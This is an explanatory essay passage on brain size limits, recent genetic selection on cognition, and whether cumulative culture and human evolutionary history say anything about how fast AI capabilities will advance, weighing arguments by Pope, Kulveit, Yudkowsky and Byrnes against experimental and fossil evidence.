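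### Wiring, delay and heat

A larger brain also needs longer connections. According to Herculano-Houzel's measurements, when the number of neurons in a primate's cortex (the brain's outer layer) doubles, the average long-distance fibre becomes about 18 percent longer. The share of neurons with such a fibre falls by about 10 percent, so larger primate brains rely more on local connections, but the volume of the wiring still more than doubles.

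Signals also take longer to travel greater distances. Nerve signals travel at 1 to 100 metres per second, so crossing 10 centimetres takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. The fibres don't get much thicker in larger primate brains, so signals probably don't travel faster to make up for the extra distance. Heat is another problem, because it grows with a brain's volume, while the surface area grows more slowly. Doubling the volume raises the heat per square centimetre of surface by about 26 percent, though blood carries much of it away.

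Neither problem rules out a bigger brain. An elephant's is two to three times as heavy as a human's, and some whales' are four to six times as heavy. But these animals' neurons are less densely packed. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* estimates that the whale has about a third as many cortical neurons as an orangutan or gorilla, which has 8 to 9 billion. Whales therefore show that a heavier brain can work, but not that a brain with more neurons than a human's can. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a whale-sized brain of 3.65 kilograms would have 212 billion neurons if it followed the primate pattern. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, it would use nearly 1,300 kilocalories a day, more than half of what a typical person's whole body uses. Energy would be a serious problem for such a brain even if its wiring worked well.

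### Whether humans are at a limit

Neanderthals are evidence against a hard limit at today's average brain size of 1,330 millilitres. Tattersall gives an average of 1,415 millilitres for Neanderthals in general and 1,567 for ten later ones. The average for those ten is about 18 percent above the modern one, although Neanderthals also had heavier bodies.

The human brain may have shrunk from an earlier maximum, but the size and date of the decline are uncertain. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports a loss of about 10 percent in the last 10,000 years, while *Cross-Modality Information Transfer* gives 13 percent in about 20,000. A decline that began 20,000 years ago conflicts with Gingerich's finding that brains kept growing until about 10,000 years ago. *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that smaller bodies alone don't explain the full decline.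 In the simulation by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, however, the brain peaks about 180,000 years ago and then loses only about 20 grams. A decline wouldn't be unusual, since *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) found that brain mass also fell along several other primate branches.

Among living people, brain size correlates with general intelligence at about 0.3, according to earlier research cited by Yudkowsky. Even if the link were entirely causal, a brain one standard deviation larger (100 to 150 millilitres) would add only about 4.5 IQ points on average. The true effect may be smaller, because childhood nutrition probably affects both brain size and intelligence. The example of John von Neumann suggests that brains can also improve without growing.

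### Recent selection on cognition

Selection could also have changed how brains work without changing their size. Geneticists look for this with polygenic scores, which add up thousands of gene variants, each weighted by its statistical link to a trait in living people.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. To separate selection from migration, they tested for each variant whether knowing when someone lived helped predict if they carried it, after accounting for how the individuals were related. Over 10,000 years, the genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. The schooling score also rose when variants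 were weighted using East Asian studies and, more weakly, using comparisons within families. The team found no change in the genetic score for brain volume.

These are changes in scores, not in intelligence. If a score accounted for a tenth of the differences in test results, a rise of 0.74 would correspond to only about 3.5 IQ points. Akbari and colleagues also warn that nobody sat tests or went to school for most of that period, so selection must have acted on something else. Many of the same variants lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, and selection may have favoured them for that reason.

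*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* used 3,244 ancient genomes from the same region and also found a rise in a general cognition score. But a separate score, for language-related variants in DNA that changed rapidly in the human lineage, stayed level for 20,000 years.

In modern societies, the direction of selection has reversed. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) studied 409,629 British people and found that those with higher scores for education and earnings had fewer children, except among older parents. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) found a similar pattern for education in the United States. The British education score is falling by only about 0.03 standard deviations per generation, but that is more than ten times as fast as it rose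 in ancient times.

Part of what these scores predict comes from upbringing. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2026) attributes 10 to 65 percent of their predictions to differences in environment. *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept* therefore cautions that the score can change without any change in the trait. The scores can't establish a past rise in intelligence from ancient DNA or a current decline from the cohort studies. But both sets of results are more consistent with a balance that shifts with how people live than with a fixed biological limit.

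### Whether the brain is near a ceiling

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, argues that evolution left little room for improvement in the brain's use of energy. He says that moving signals along wires takes much of the energy in a dense computer. A brain half as wide that did the same work would use half as much energy in its wires, but as much as before in its synapses, the junctions between neurons. If total power barely fell, each square centimetre of surface would have to shed nearly four times as much heat. So the brain's size doesn't show that selection missed an easy gain.

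Yudkowsky has given a very different estimate of the room left. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at room temperature 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses that each act about once a second, each synaptic event uses enough energy for about 70 million erasures. He concludes that thinking could run a million times faster without more exotic hardware. Cannell replies that this minimum leaves out the energy needed to move signals over a distance. That is a good reason to doubt the factor of a million, although Yudkowsky points out that a nerve impulse requires ions to be pumped back along its whole path, while light in an optical fibre does not.

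Cannell's critics have a simpler reply, that the brain may be very efficient under biological constraints, but this matters little to a machine that is free of even one important constraint. Efficiency per watt is also different from total ability. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If its chips needed a thousand times as much energy as a brain for the same work, it could still do the work of 5,000 brains. Whether that work would add up to one superior mind depends on the software.

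Cannell also suggests that the human brain is already too large for the amount a person can learn in a lifetime. He bases this on the Chinchilla results, which describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a language model's size and its training data. But a rule for dividing a fixed amount doesn't imply that a larger model is useless, and nobody has a reliable way to convert neurons and years of experience into parameters and text.

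James Miles (2024) argues for a different kind of ceiling in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He thinks high intelligence needs language and large, cooperative groups, but once culture rather than kinship holds those groups together, natural selection has nothing left to act on and intelligence stops rising, on any planet. Ancient DNA counts against this, since Akbari and colleagues found hundreds of variants under selection within the last 10,000 years. Even in a large society, people's abilities can still affect how many of their children survive. Miles's ceiling also applies only to minds that evolve naturally, not to those that engineers build.

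### What a data centre pays instead

The width of a mother's pelvis does not limit the size of a data centre, and the data centre's owners can supply far more than the 20 watts a human brain uses. Developers can also copy trained models, so each copy does not have to learn from scratch as a child does.

Electricity, chips and cooling still cost money for an AI in a data centre, and distance delays signals there as it does in the brain. Light in a fibre crosses a 200-metre building in about a microsecond, while even the fastest nerve signal would travel only a tenth of a millimetre in that time. But a chip running at two billion cycles per second goes through 2,000 cycles before the light arrives. Chips are also nearly flat, so doubling a chip's length and width makes room for four times as many circuits but only twice as many connections along its edges.

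The rule from the energy example also applies to the owners, who should add chips until the last million dollars spent on them earns no more than it would elsewhere. But the owners can raise their budget by selling the model's services or borrowing money, while an ape's energy budget is limited by the hours it can spend eating each day.

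## Learning that died with each animal, and how culture kept it

The usual explanation for what humans achieved after their brains stopped growing is cumulative culture, which is knowledge that people pass on and improve until it exceeds what any one person could invent. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope builds on this explanation to argue that culture caused the human leap and that AI developers have no similar leap ahead of them.

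Pope starts with the fact that what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A wolf's brain adjusts its connections billions of times over the wolf's lifetime, but its cubs have to start learning from the beginning, so the species improves only as fast as its genes change.

Human children also start from scratch, but they learn from people who already know a great deal. Pope compares this to distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of an older one. Once each generation passes on part of what it learned, knowledge can grow as fast as brains learn rather than as fast as genes change, and progress accelerates without any improvement in the brain. Pope thinks ancestral brains had improved smoothly for a long time, but that this mattered little until culture could store what those brains learned.

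*Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (berglund, 2020) also argues that humans leapt ahead because the mechanism of improvement changed from genes to culture, so a comparable leap in AI would need its own change of mechanism.

### Pope's arithmetic

Pope estimates the difference in speed as follows:

2 brain updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates per person

1.26 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000 lasting updates per generation

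Selection makes one update per generation, so culture comes out roughly 100,000 times faster.

Most of these inputs are guesses. Pope calls two updates per second conservative, and he assumes that one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, a share nobody has measured. But even if only one part in ten million survived, culture would still be 126 times faster.

Counting one brain update as equal to one generation of selection is more doubtful. Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more, but a generation of selection acts on thousands of genes across a whole population, and in the example from Hledík and colleagues it could add as many as 600 bits. If each lasting brain update adds one bit, culture is then only about 200 times faster. Under Worden's limit of one bit per generation, Pope's figure doesn't change.

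The history of migration supports the conclusion without these guesses. People left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, according to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). That is about 800 to 1,200 generations, roughly the time a single mutation with a 3 percent advantage needs to spread through a population of half a million. In that time, people worked out how to sew fitted clothing, build shelters and hunt unfamiliar animals, and local genetic changes played only a small part.

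### Whether AI training wastes as much

Pope argues that the human leap was so large because evolution had been wasting so much of what animals learned. Each generation went through billions of learning steps and then lost the results, until culture began to save them. AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into one large training run, and what the model learns stays in its parameters. Pope doubts that OpenAI's experiments to design GPT-4 used as much computing power in total as the final training run.

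Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but this wastes much less than the loss of each animal's learning did, because each model uses much more computing than the one before. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, all the earlier annual runs together used only a third as much computing as the latest one (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). Even perfect reuse of that work would add only a third to the latest run's total. Culture, by contrast, preserved learning whose steps had outnumbered those of natural selection by a billion to one.

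Researchers have also put one learning process inside another. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an outer loop searches for a starting point from which an inner loop can learn new tasks quickly. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance. Pope takes this as a sign that splitting computing so unevenly between the loops is inefficient.

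Since Pope wrote, developers have moved somewhat closer to such an arrangement by using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. If a model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 words each between updates, it does ten million words of inner work for each outer step, which is still far less than a billion. The training saves part of what the attempts found, because it strengthens the steps that led to right answers, whereas a wolf's genes record nothing of what the wolf learned.

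### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that evolution had left such a large gain unused. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, Kulveit (2023) points out that animals already pass on much besides genes. Young animals learn by watching their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones and helpful microbes, and beavers inherit dams. Since such channels are useful and have evolved many times, Kulveit finds it odd that only humans would have gained so much from expanding one.

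Kulveit's most specific example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this, and he infers that monkeys are well able to copy their parents. That goes too far, because a neuron's response to a visible action doesn't show that the monkey can learn the action by watching.

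Kulveit suggests that culture was more like a second evolutionary process than a wider channel, with ideas that vary, spread and die out. This process runs on many brains at once and continues after they die, and it produced the use of fire, language and trade. To show how abruptly it could begin, he imagines a world in which repeating a certain 128 bits, the length of 16 typed characters, casts a spell that raises fitness by 50 percent. Apes in that world might be able to copy 128 bits for millions of years and gain nothing until one of them stumbled on the right string. If something like symbolic language was such a discovery in human history, then a single discovery can cause a leap, and nobody can rule out that AI will make a similar one.

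He also warns against inferring what started culture from the traits of modern people. Children today learn far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but some ten thousand generations of life with culture have shaped those children, so their talent for learning may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are more harmless than wolves, but that doesn't explain how wolves came to live with people.

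Pope replied that the other channels are roughly full, so they give each generation a fixed advantage. Suppose selection adds one unit of ability per generation and parents can pass on at most 50 units of learned skill. After 1,000 generations the species has 1,050 units, compared with 1,000 from selection alone. If each generation could instead add ten units of learned skill to a store with no limit, the species would have 11,000.

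Pope added that he wasn't trying to explain why humans in particular made the transition. He said language and a favourable environment may also have been necessary, but so was a large reserve of unused learning, which AI training doesn't have. Kulveit answered that Pope was using "reserve" so broadly that the claim had become hard to test, and asked whether the energy stored in firewood would count.

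Pope is right that culture could not have produced the leap if brains had learned little. But this rules out a similar leap in AI only if AI has no large unused resource of any kind, and Pope has made that case for only one kind. Kulveit makes a useful comparison to telephone wires, which carried only voices for decades until modems let them carry far more information.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

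If Pope is right, humans should differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from others. Psychologists have proposed a version of this idea, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that children have specialised skills for understanding and learning from other people, and that most other human mental advantages develop from those skills. The rival view is that humans have more general intelligence, in which case young children should outdo apes at everything.

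*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks, which included tracking a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two quantities, and solving a simple problem after watching someone else solve it. The table gives the average share of correct responses.

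| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

On physical tasks, the children did no better than the chimpanzees. When they had to use a stick to reach a reward, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of the children. The children's advantage was almost entirely on social tasks, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts.

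The children's lead on social tasks is less certain than the averages make it look. A third of the social score comes from only three trials of learning by watching. Without those trials, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 points to 20. A human also gave the demonstrations, which may have helped the children, although Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made no significant difference. The children also beat the apes on three tasks about hidden causes, such as working out from a noise which cup holds the reward. Herrmann's team therefore allows that the distinctive human skill may be reasoning about unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

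Age is a bigger problem for conclusions about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years of development ahead of them. Equal scores therefore don't show that an adult human raised without culture would reason like an ape. The children had also been talking for about a year, so they had already begun to learn from their culture.

### What people can't work out alone

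Stranded explorers offer a test with adults. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two ships into the Canadian Arctic with food for three years. Ice trapped them at King William Island, and everyone died, although the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years. According to Boyd and colleagues, the Netsilik and their neighbours sewed layered clothing from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and found seals by their breathing holes in the ice. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, so they lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow to keep it from breaking. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress, hunt and drive dogs, and his crew survived.

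Franklin's men are a poor test of human ingenuity, since they had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and had far more people to feed than a Netsilik camp did. The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because the same people lived in the same place with and without the knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older members. The survivors no longer had kayaks, bows or fishing spears, which they remembered but couldn't make, and their numbers fell. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island brought the missing tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted at once.

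These cases show that human intelligence isn't enough by itself to produce what a human society knows. But every inventor of the Arctic bow had a human brain, so the cases don't show how much intelligence it takes to build up such knowledge, or whether our ancestors had to become better thinkers as well as better at passing on what they learned.

### Skills that animals can copy but not invent

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues saw no convincing case of animals gradually building up skills too complex for an individual to learn alone. Two experiments published in 2024 weaken part of this contrast with humans.

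van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a puzzle box in the enclosures of two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia, with 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. Nobody solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and over the next 39 sessions 14 other chimpanzees learned the trick. Their statistical model strongly favoured learning from others over independent discovery. Many chimpanzees that watched often never learned, however, and three months is far short of a lifetime.

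Even insects can do something similar. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to uncover sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside trained ones, 5 learned to open the box.

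In both experiments, people invented the skill. The bees wouldn't learn the first step until the researchers put a temporary reward under the blue tab. The results show that animals can pass on a skill they are unlikely to discover themselves, but not that they would ever invent such skills and then improve them. Results also vary with the task. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn to make stone tools despite six kinds of demonstration and help.

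Some evidence points to gradual improvement in the wild. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas after hunting or other human activity had wiped out the local herds. The newcomers didn't migrate at first, but over decades their migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grass at higher altitudes. The same review reports that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years. In that time, the tradition hasn't turned into anything like human technology.

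Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such cases that accumulation and accurate copying don't set humans apart. They compared human culture with animal cultures and with several other channels on Kulveit's list. Leafcutter ants, for example, have passed fungus from mother to daughter colony for millions of years, and it now differs genetically from wild fungus. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan explains that these other systems accumulate changes for a while and then stop, whereas human culture can keep going. He suggests that people can plan in nested steps, as when cooking breakfast includes the subgoal of getting out the pots, which has its own steps. Animals may not be able to imagine such long sequences, which would limit what their cultures can contain.

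This fits Pope's picture of channels that fill up, but it also supports Kulveit. If the limit was in how animals think, the leap depended on a change in individual minds, and better transmission alone would not have been enough. There is still little evidence that nested planning was the cause. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, call the question "an unresolved challenge".

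Winters and Charbonneau also built a model in which one string of zeros and ones represents a society's culture and another represents the problems it faces. The closer the match, the more effective the culture. If the culture is 0110 and the problems are 0111, three of the four digits match, so effectiveness is 0.75. Longer strings can bring in more resources, which the society uses to change both strings, but they also take more resources to maintain. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Growth continued without limit only in rare cases, when culture and problems changed together and each selected for a good fit with the other. The model doesn't include brains, so it can't test whether better ones would help, but it does show that a society could stall even with everything it needs to pass on knowledge.

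### Whether the leap is evidence about AI

Pope concludes that forecasters have no reason to cite evolution when they predict how fast AI will develop. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). If civilisation had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, he argues, people would surely have taken that as a reason to expect slow progress in AI, so the leap that did happen must be some evidence for fast progress.

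Pope's answer uses the same reasoning as Christiano's argument that we can learn only so much from the human case. He thinks a human leap was almost certain whether or not learning systems generally tend to leap ahead, because so much learning was being lost when animals died that a leap was bound to follow once culture could preserve it. Seeing the leap therefore barely changes the odds that such a general tendency exists. If the leap had been almost certain with that tendency but only 50 percent likely without it, seeing it would roughly double those odds.

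Mowshowitz accepted that an inevitable event is no evidence, but he wasn't convinced that this one was inevitable. He has some support, since *Homo sapiens* lived without farming for roughly 96 percent of its history and no other species with traditions has made the leap. Still, the delay counts against Pope only if a general tendency to leap would have made the human leap more likely or brought it sooner, and nobody has shown that it would. The human case seems to be weak evidence for leaps in general, and a forecaster who cites it to change the odds by more than a factor of two or three is probably relying on something else.

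Mowshowitz also objects that AI could gain from something much like culture. Pope allows that AI systems might speed up progress by doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the human one. Mowshowitz compares these processes to people working out how to teach each other and creating better teaching material. Pope replied that gathering data is moderately similar to what humans did, but that AI research is much less so, because humans never redesigned their own brains. He added that forecasters should study each process directly.

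### Byrnes's three requirements

Byrnes thinks Pope has described only part of what makes culture powerful. He argues that open-ended progress requires generation (producing new ideas and passing them on), selection (keeping the ones that work) and accumulation (building on those). Evolution does all three with genes, as science does with ideas. Pope's argument is mostly about how much information each generation passes on, and language models do well by that measure because they absorb so much human writing. But a system that spreads ideas without selecting among them will also spread nonsense.

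Selection can rely on outside tests or on judgement. The program AlphaZero could learn chess by playing itself, without human games, because the rules determine who won. Proof assistants such as Lean provide a similar test for mathematics by checking each step of an argument. As an example of judgement, Byrnes points out that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out with more mathematical knowledge and better judgement, even though they had no outside test of which ideas were right.

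Byrnes considers judgement essential in most fields because tests are slow and expensive, and because someone has to decide which tests to run. That is probably true of research, but culture can achieve a surprising amount with less judgement. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews laboratory studies in which volunteers pass on and modify objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets, or solutions to difficult problems. Some of these studies found that performance can improve from one person to the next even if nobody correctly understands why a solution works, as long as people copy successful solutions.

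In early 2025, Byrnes judged that public models did not meet all three requirements to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can change a belief permanently, and a scientific community can remove the mistake from its textbooks. A model could correct itself only within a single conversation or when its developers retrained it.

The models of late 2026 clearly generate new ideas, at least in mathematics, as their proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows. They have also become better at selection there. According to OpenAI, the proof was found on October 18 and formalized in Lean the next day. If the models reached it before the formal check, they must have been able to judge many of their own steps, which Byrnes had said the models of his time couldn't do. But this ability is uneven. In Epoch AI's November tests on its own research tasks, models tended to reuse existing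 ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

Accumulation is the requirement that AI meets least well. In Kulveit's example, someone explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, where the information is no longer available to the model. Today's agents can keep notes and look them up later, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed after its release. When a model produces a new proof, people still publish it, and developers can train later models on it. Human culture also works this way, since scientists don't biologically inherit what their teachers learned. But much of what a model works out is never written up and is lost when the task ends.

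AI therefore does have a reserve of discarded learning, contrary to Pope's argument. To estimate its size, suppose a company uses ten times as much computing to run a model as it used to train it. Even if all that work taught the model something, saving what it learned would be like training with about ten times as much computing, which is a year and a half of growth in training compute at the recent rate. Much of the work would teach the model little, because it repeats what the model can already do. Copies of a model could share what they learned more directly than people can, by updating one common set of parameters, so the gain might arrive quickly. It would still be far smaller than the factor of a billion in Pope's account of human evolution.

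## Whether each step up in intelligence became harder to evolve

Natural selection had to turn a brain something like a chimpanzee's into one that could sustain culture. Forecasters want to know whether each improvement was harder to evolve than the one before. If so, an AI that tries to improve itself may soon stall, because the problems would get harder much faster than its abilities improved. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that the history of human ancestors shows no sharp slowdown of this kind. All his evidence is indirect, because nobody can test the intelligence of an extinct species.

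### The pace of brain growth

The simplest evidence is how long each stage took. If improvements had become steeply harder to evolve, the later stages should have taken much longer. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years after the earliest *Australopithecus afarensis*, and *Homo sapiens* about 1.6 million years after that. By Tattersall's averages, brain volume rose by 85 percent over the first interval and by roughly 70 percent over the second.

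Yudkowsky expected the objection that he had picked three species with convenient dates. He replied that tools, campfires and the shape of the throat also seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising pace, but he admitted that this was hand-waving. Brain volume is easier to measure, but intelligence doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to it.

Püschel and colleagues support him on the pace, since they found faster brain growth in the later species. Neanderthals had the fastest growth, and the result held in all 24 versions of the analysis. One weakness is that 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate, so the team drew one for each at random from the range for its species.

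However, Püschel and colleagues conclude that a single constant pressure can't explain the growth in brain size. Growth rates differ so much between species that selection for larger brains was probably stronger in some species and periods than in others. This weakens the argument from timing, because stronger selection can maintain the pace of evolution even if each step is harder to evolve.

### Brains that grew as they became more efficient

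Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets an animal's brain do the same thinking on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit the deer it hunts, more thinking doesn't help it, and selection will favour a smaller brain that does the same work. Because human ancestors' brains grew instead, he concludes that better-designed brains made extra thinking more valuable, and so worth even more energy. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting overall.

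In the earlier energy example, fitness was *B*^0.2 × *R*^0.8, and the best brain used 20 of the animal's 100 units of energy. If a better design doubles the thinking an animal gets from each unit of energy, it raises fitness by the same factor at every brain size, so the best size is still 20. Greater efficiency favors a larger brain only if the benefit of extra thinking diminishes more slowly than it does in this example.

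But brains can grow for other reasons. In the same example, finding more food also leads to a larger brain, even though each extra unit of thinking is worth less than the last. Human ancestors did find more energy, so their larger brains don't prove that extra thinking remained as valuable as before.

Human brains have probably shrunk in the recent past, which is also awkward for Yudkowsky's reasoning. He accepts that the benefits of more thinking, or of a larger brain, may have levelled off by then. The shrinkage wouldn't mean that people became less intelligent, since a more efficient brain can do the same work at a smaller size.

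He draws a safer conclusion about hardware. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees' brains, so this step didn't require a hundredfold increase, even though the larger brain had to accommodate millions of years of design improvements. That counts against the view that every equal gain in intelligence takes ten times as much hardware. In AI, by contrast, the computing used in the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about the same number of points each year. But a point on the index is not a natural unit of intelligence, so the comparison is loose.

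### One species far ahead of the rest

Many species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thinks the same would be true of intelligence if it had become steeply harder to improve, because the leading species would have slowed down while others caught up. In that case, chimpanzees should by now have at least a simple form of language without complex grammar.

This assumes that other species were under similar selection for intelligence. If Christiano is right, selection hardly favoured the relevant abilities in the ancestors of chimpanzees, so there is little reason to expect them to have caught up. The gap is also wide partly because our closest competitors are extinct, including Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests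 that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times, and that our species then took over the niche and drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals. If it did, our species would have no close rival today whether or not intelligence had become harder to improve.

### Whether stronger selection could hide a slowdown

Yudkowsky concedes that selection on brains probably became much stronger in human ancestors, since humans compete with their wits far more than scorpions do. He considers a thousandfold increase. But he argues that a mutation with a very small advantage usually disappears, so the mutations that spread must each have given a larger advantage than that. If the advantages had become too small, evolution would have nearly stopped.

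The weakness of this argument is that a mutation needs a minimum gain in fitness to spread, which is not the same as a minimum gain in intelligence. Let *a* be how much a typical helpful mutation improves thinking, and *b* how much fitness each unit of better thinking brings. The mutation's advantage is then *s* = *ab*. It has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading and improves thinking by *a* if it does, so on average each new mutation of this kind improves the species' thinking by

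2*s* × *a* = 2*a*²*b*

If later mutations improve thinking only half as much, selection on thinking has to be four times as strong for thinking to improve as fast as before. If they improve it a tenth as much, selection has to be a hundred times as strong. This assumes helpful mutations occur as often as before. If they also become rarer, selection has to be stronger still.

Stronger selection can therefore hide a limited decline in returns. A thousandfold increase in selection could hide a fall in returns to about a thirtieth of their earlier level. An increase that large isn't absurd for an ability that had brought apes almost no benefit, such as a talent for teaching. Yudkowsky makes an allowance for sexual selection, in which someone who seems only slightly cleverer than their rivals may win far more mates. But any increase in selection on intelligence has the same effect, because it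 raises the fitness gained from a given improvement in thinking.

He has a better argument from anatomy. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with no major new organ. Mutations that depend on one another spread slowly, so even very strong selection could not have built a complicated new design since the two lineages split. This supports his view that a fairly small change to an ape's mind made the difference. But a small change can be hard to find, like the 128-bit spell in Kulveit's example.

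The fossils and the genetics together make it unlikely that each stage of human evolution needed ten times as much selection as the one before. They are compatible with returns that declined more gently, and they provide no evidence about minds beyond the human level.

### Gains that happen only once

Even if human evolution didn't slow down, some of its gains may not be repeatable. Yudkowsky raises this argument against his own position. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees, share knowledge through language, and can grasp abstract ideas such as the number thirty-seven. If these differences explain much of human success, bigger or better brains explain less of it. An AI that starts with language and abstract thought can't gain them again.

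Starting to share discoveries could have produced a large one-time gain. Suppose a species' accumulated knowledge is proportional to its population multiplied by the fraction of each member's discoveries that others learn. A hundred million animals that share nothing accumulate nothing, while a thousand that share 1 percent accumulate 10 units, so a little sharing beats any advantage in numbers over a species that shares nothing. But a thousand animals that share everything accumulate only 1,000 units, compared with a million units for a hundred million that share 1 percent. An AI that communicated perfectly might therefore still not overtake a much larger civilisation that communicates badly.

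Yudkowsky replies that the printing press brought enormous gains long after speech and writing, so the benefits of communication did not all come at the start. Humans also can't copy a skill from one brain to another or duplicate their best scientists. He doubts that such a young species has already gained 99 percent of what communication can offer.

The idea of a one-time gain in generality comes from a result in computer science. Any computer that can perform a certain basic set of operations can, given enough time and memory, simulate any other computer. Perhaps human minds have crossed a similar threshold and can understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky responds by imagining an immortal person who can't learn linear algebra. This person could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could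 in principle do the same, so the threshold doesn't explain why humans outperform mice.

This is a good answer on generality. On communication, he shows that more gains are possible, but not how large they are. Developers can already copy a model perfectly, and the copies help get more work done. But if a model tends to stick with its first attempt, as Epoch AI found in its November tests, a thousand copies will have the same weakness.

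### Whether engineers follow the same curve

Yudkowsky argues that each stage should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. Engineers can plan several steps ahead, and they don't have to wait for a gene to spread. Natural selection's main advantage is that it started hundreds of millions of years earlier.

He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI with the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach human level, because selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a cake, and argues that an engineer who could build the parts of the brain that apes and humans share should not get stuck on the small remainder.

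The prediction doesn't strictly follow. The first stage could be vastly easier for engineers than it was for natural selection, and the second only slightly easier, in which case both might take 80 years. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but unlikely, because nothing suggests that the relative difficulties follow that pattern.

AI does not provide a clear test of whether each step up in intelligence gets harder, because it has not gained abilities in the order that human ancestors did. It learned to write without first gaining the abilities of an ape. It also proves old conjectures but falls short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, so it has no single level of intelligence to compare with that of *Homo erectus*.

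Yudkowsky wrote in a footnote that if the second stage took as long as the first, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* with something that worked very differently, much as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. Today's AI models fit this description fairly well. The speed of progress on their remaining weaknesses therefore wouldn't confirm or refute his prediction, because nobody has built the kind of system it describes.

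### Whether evolution was lucky

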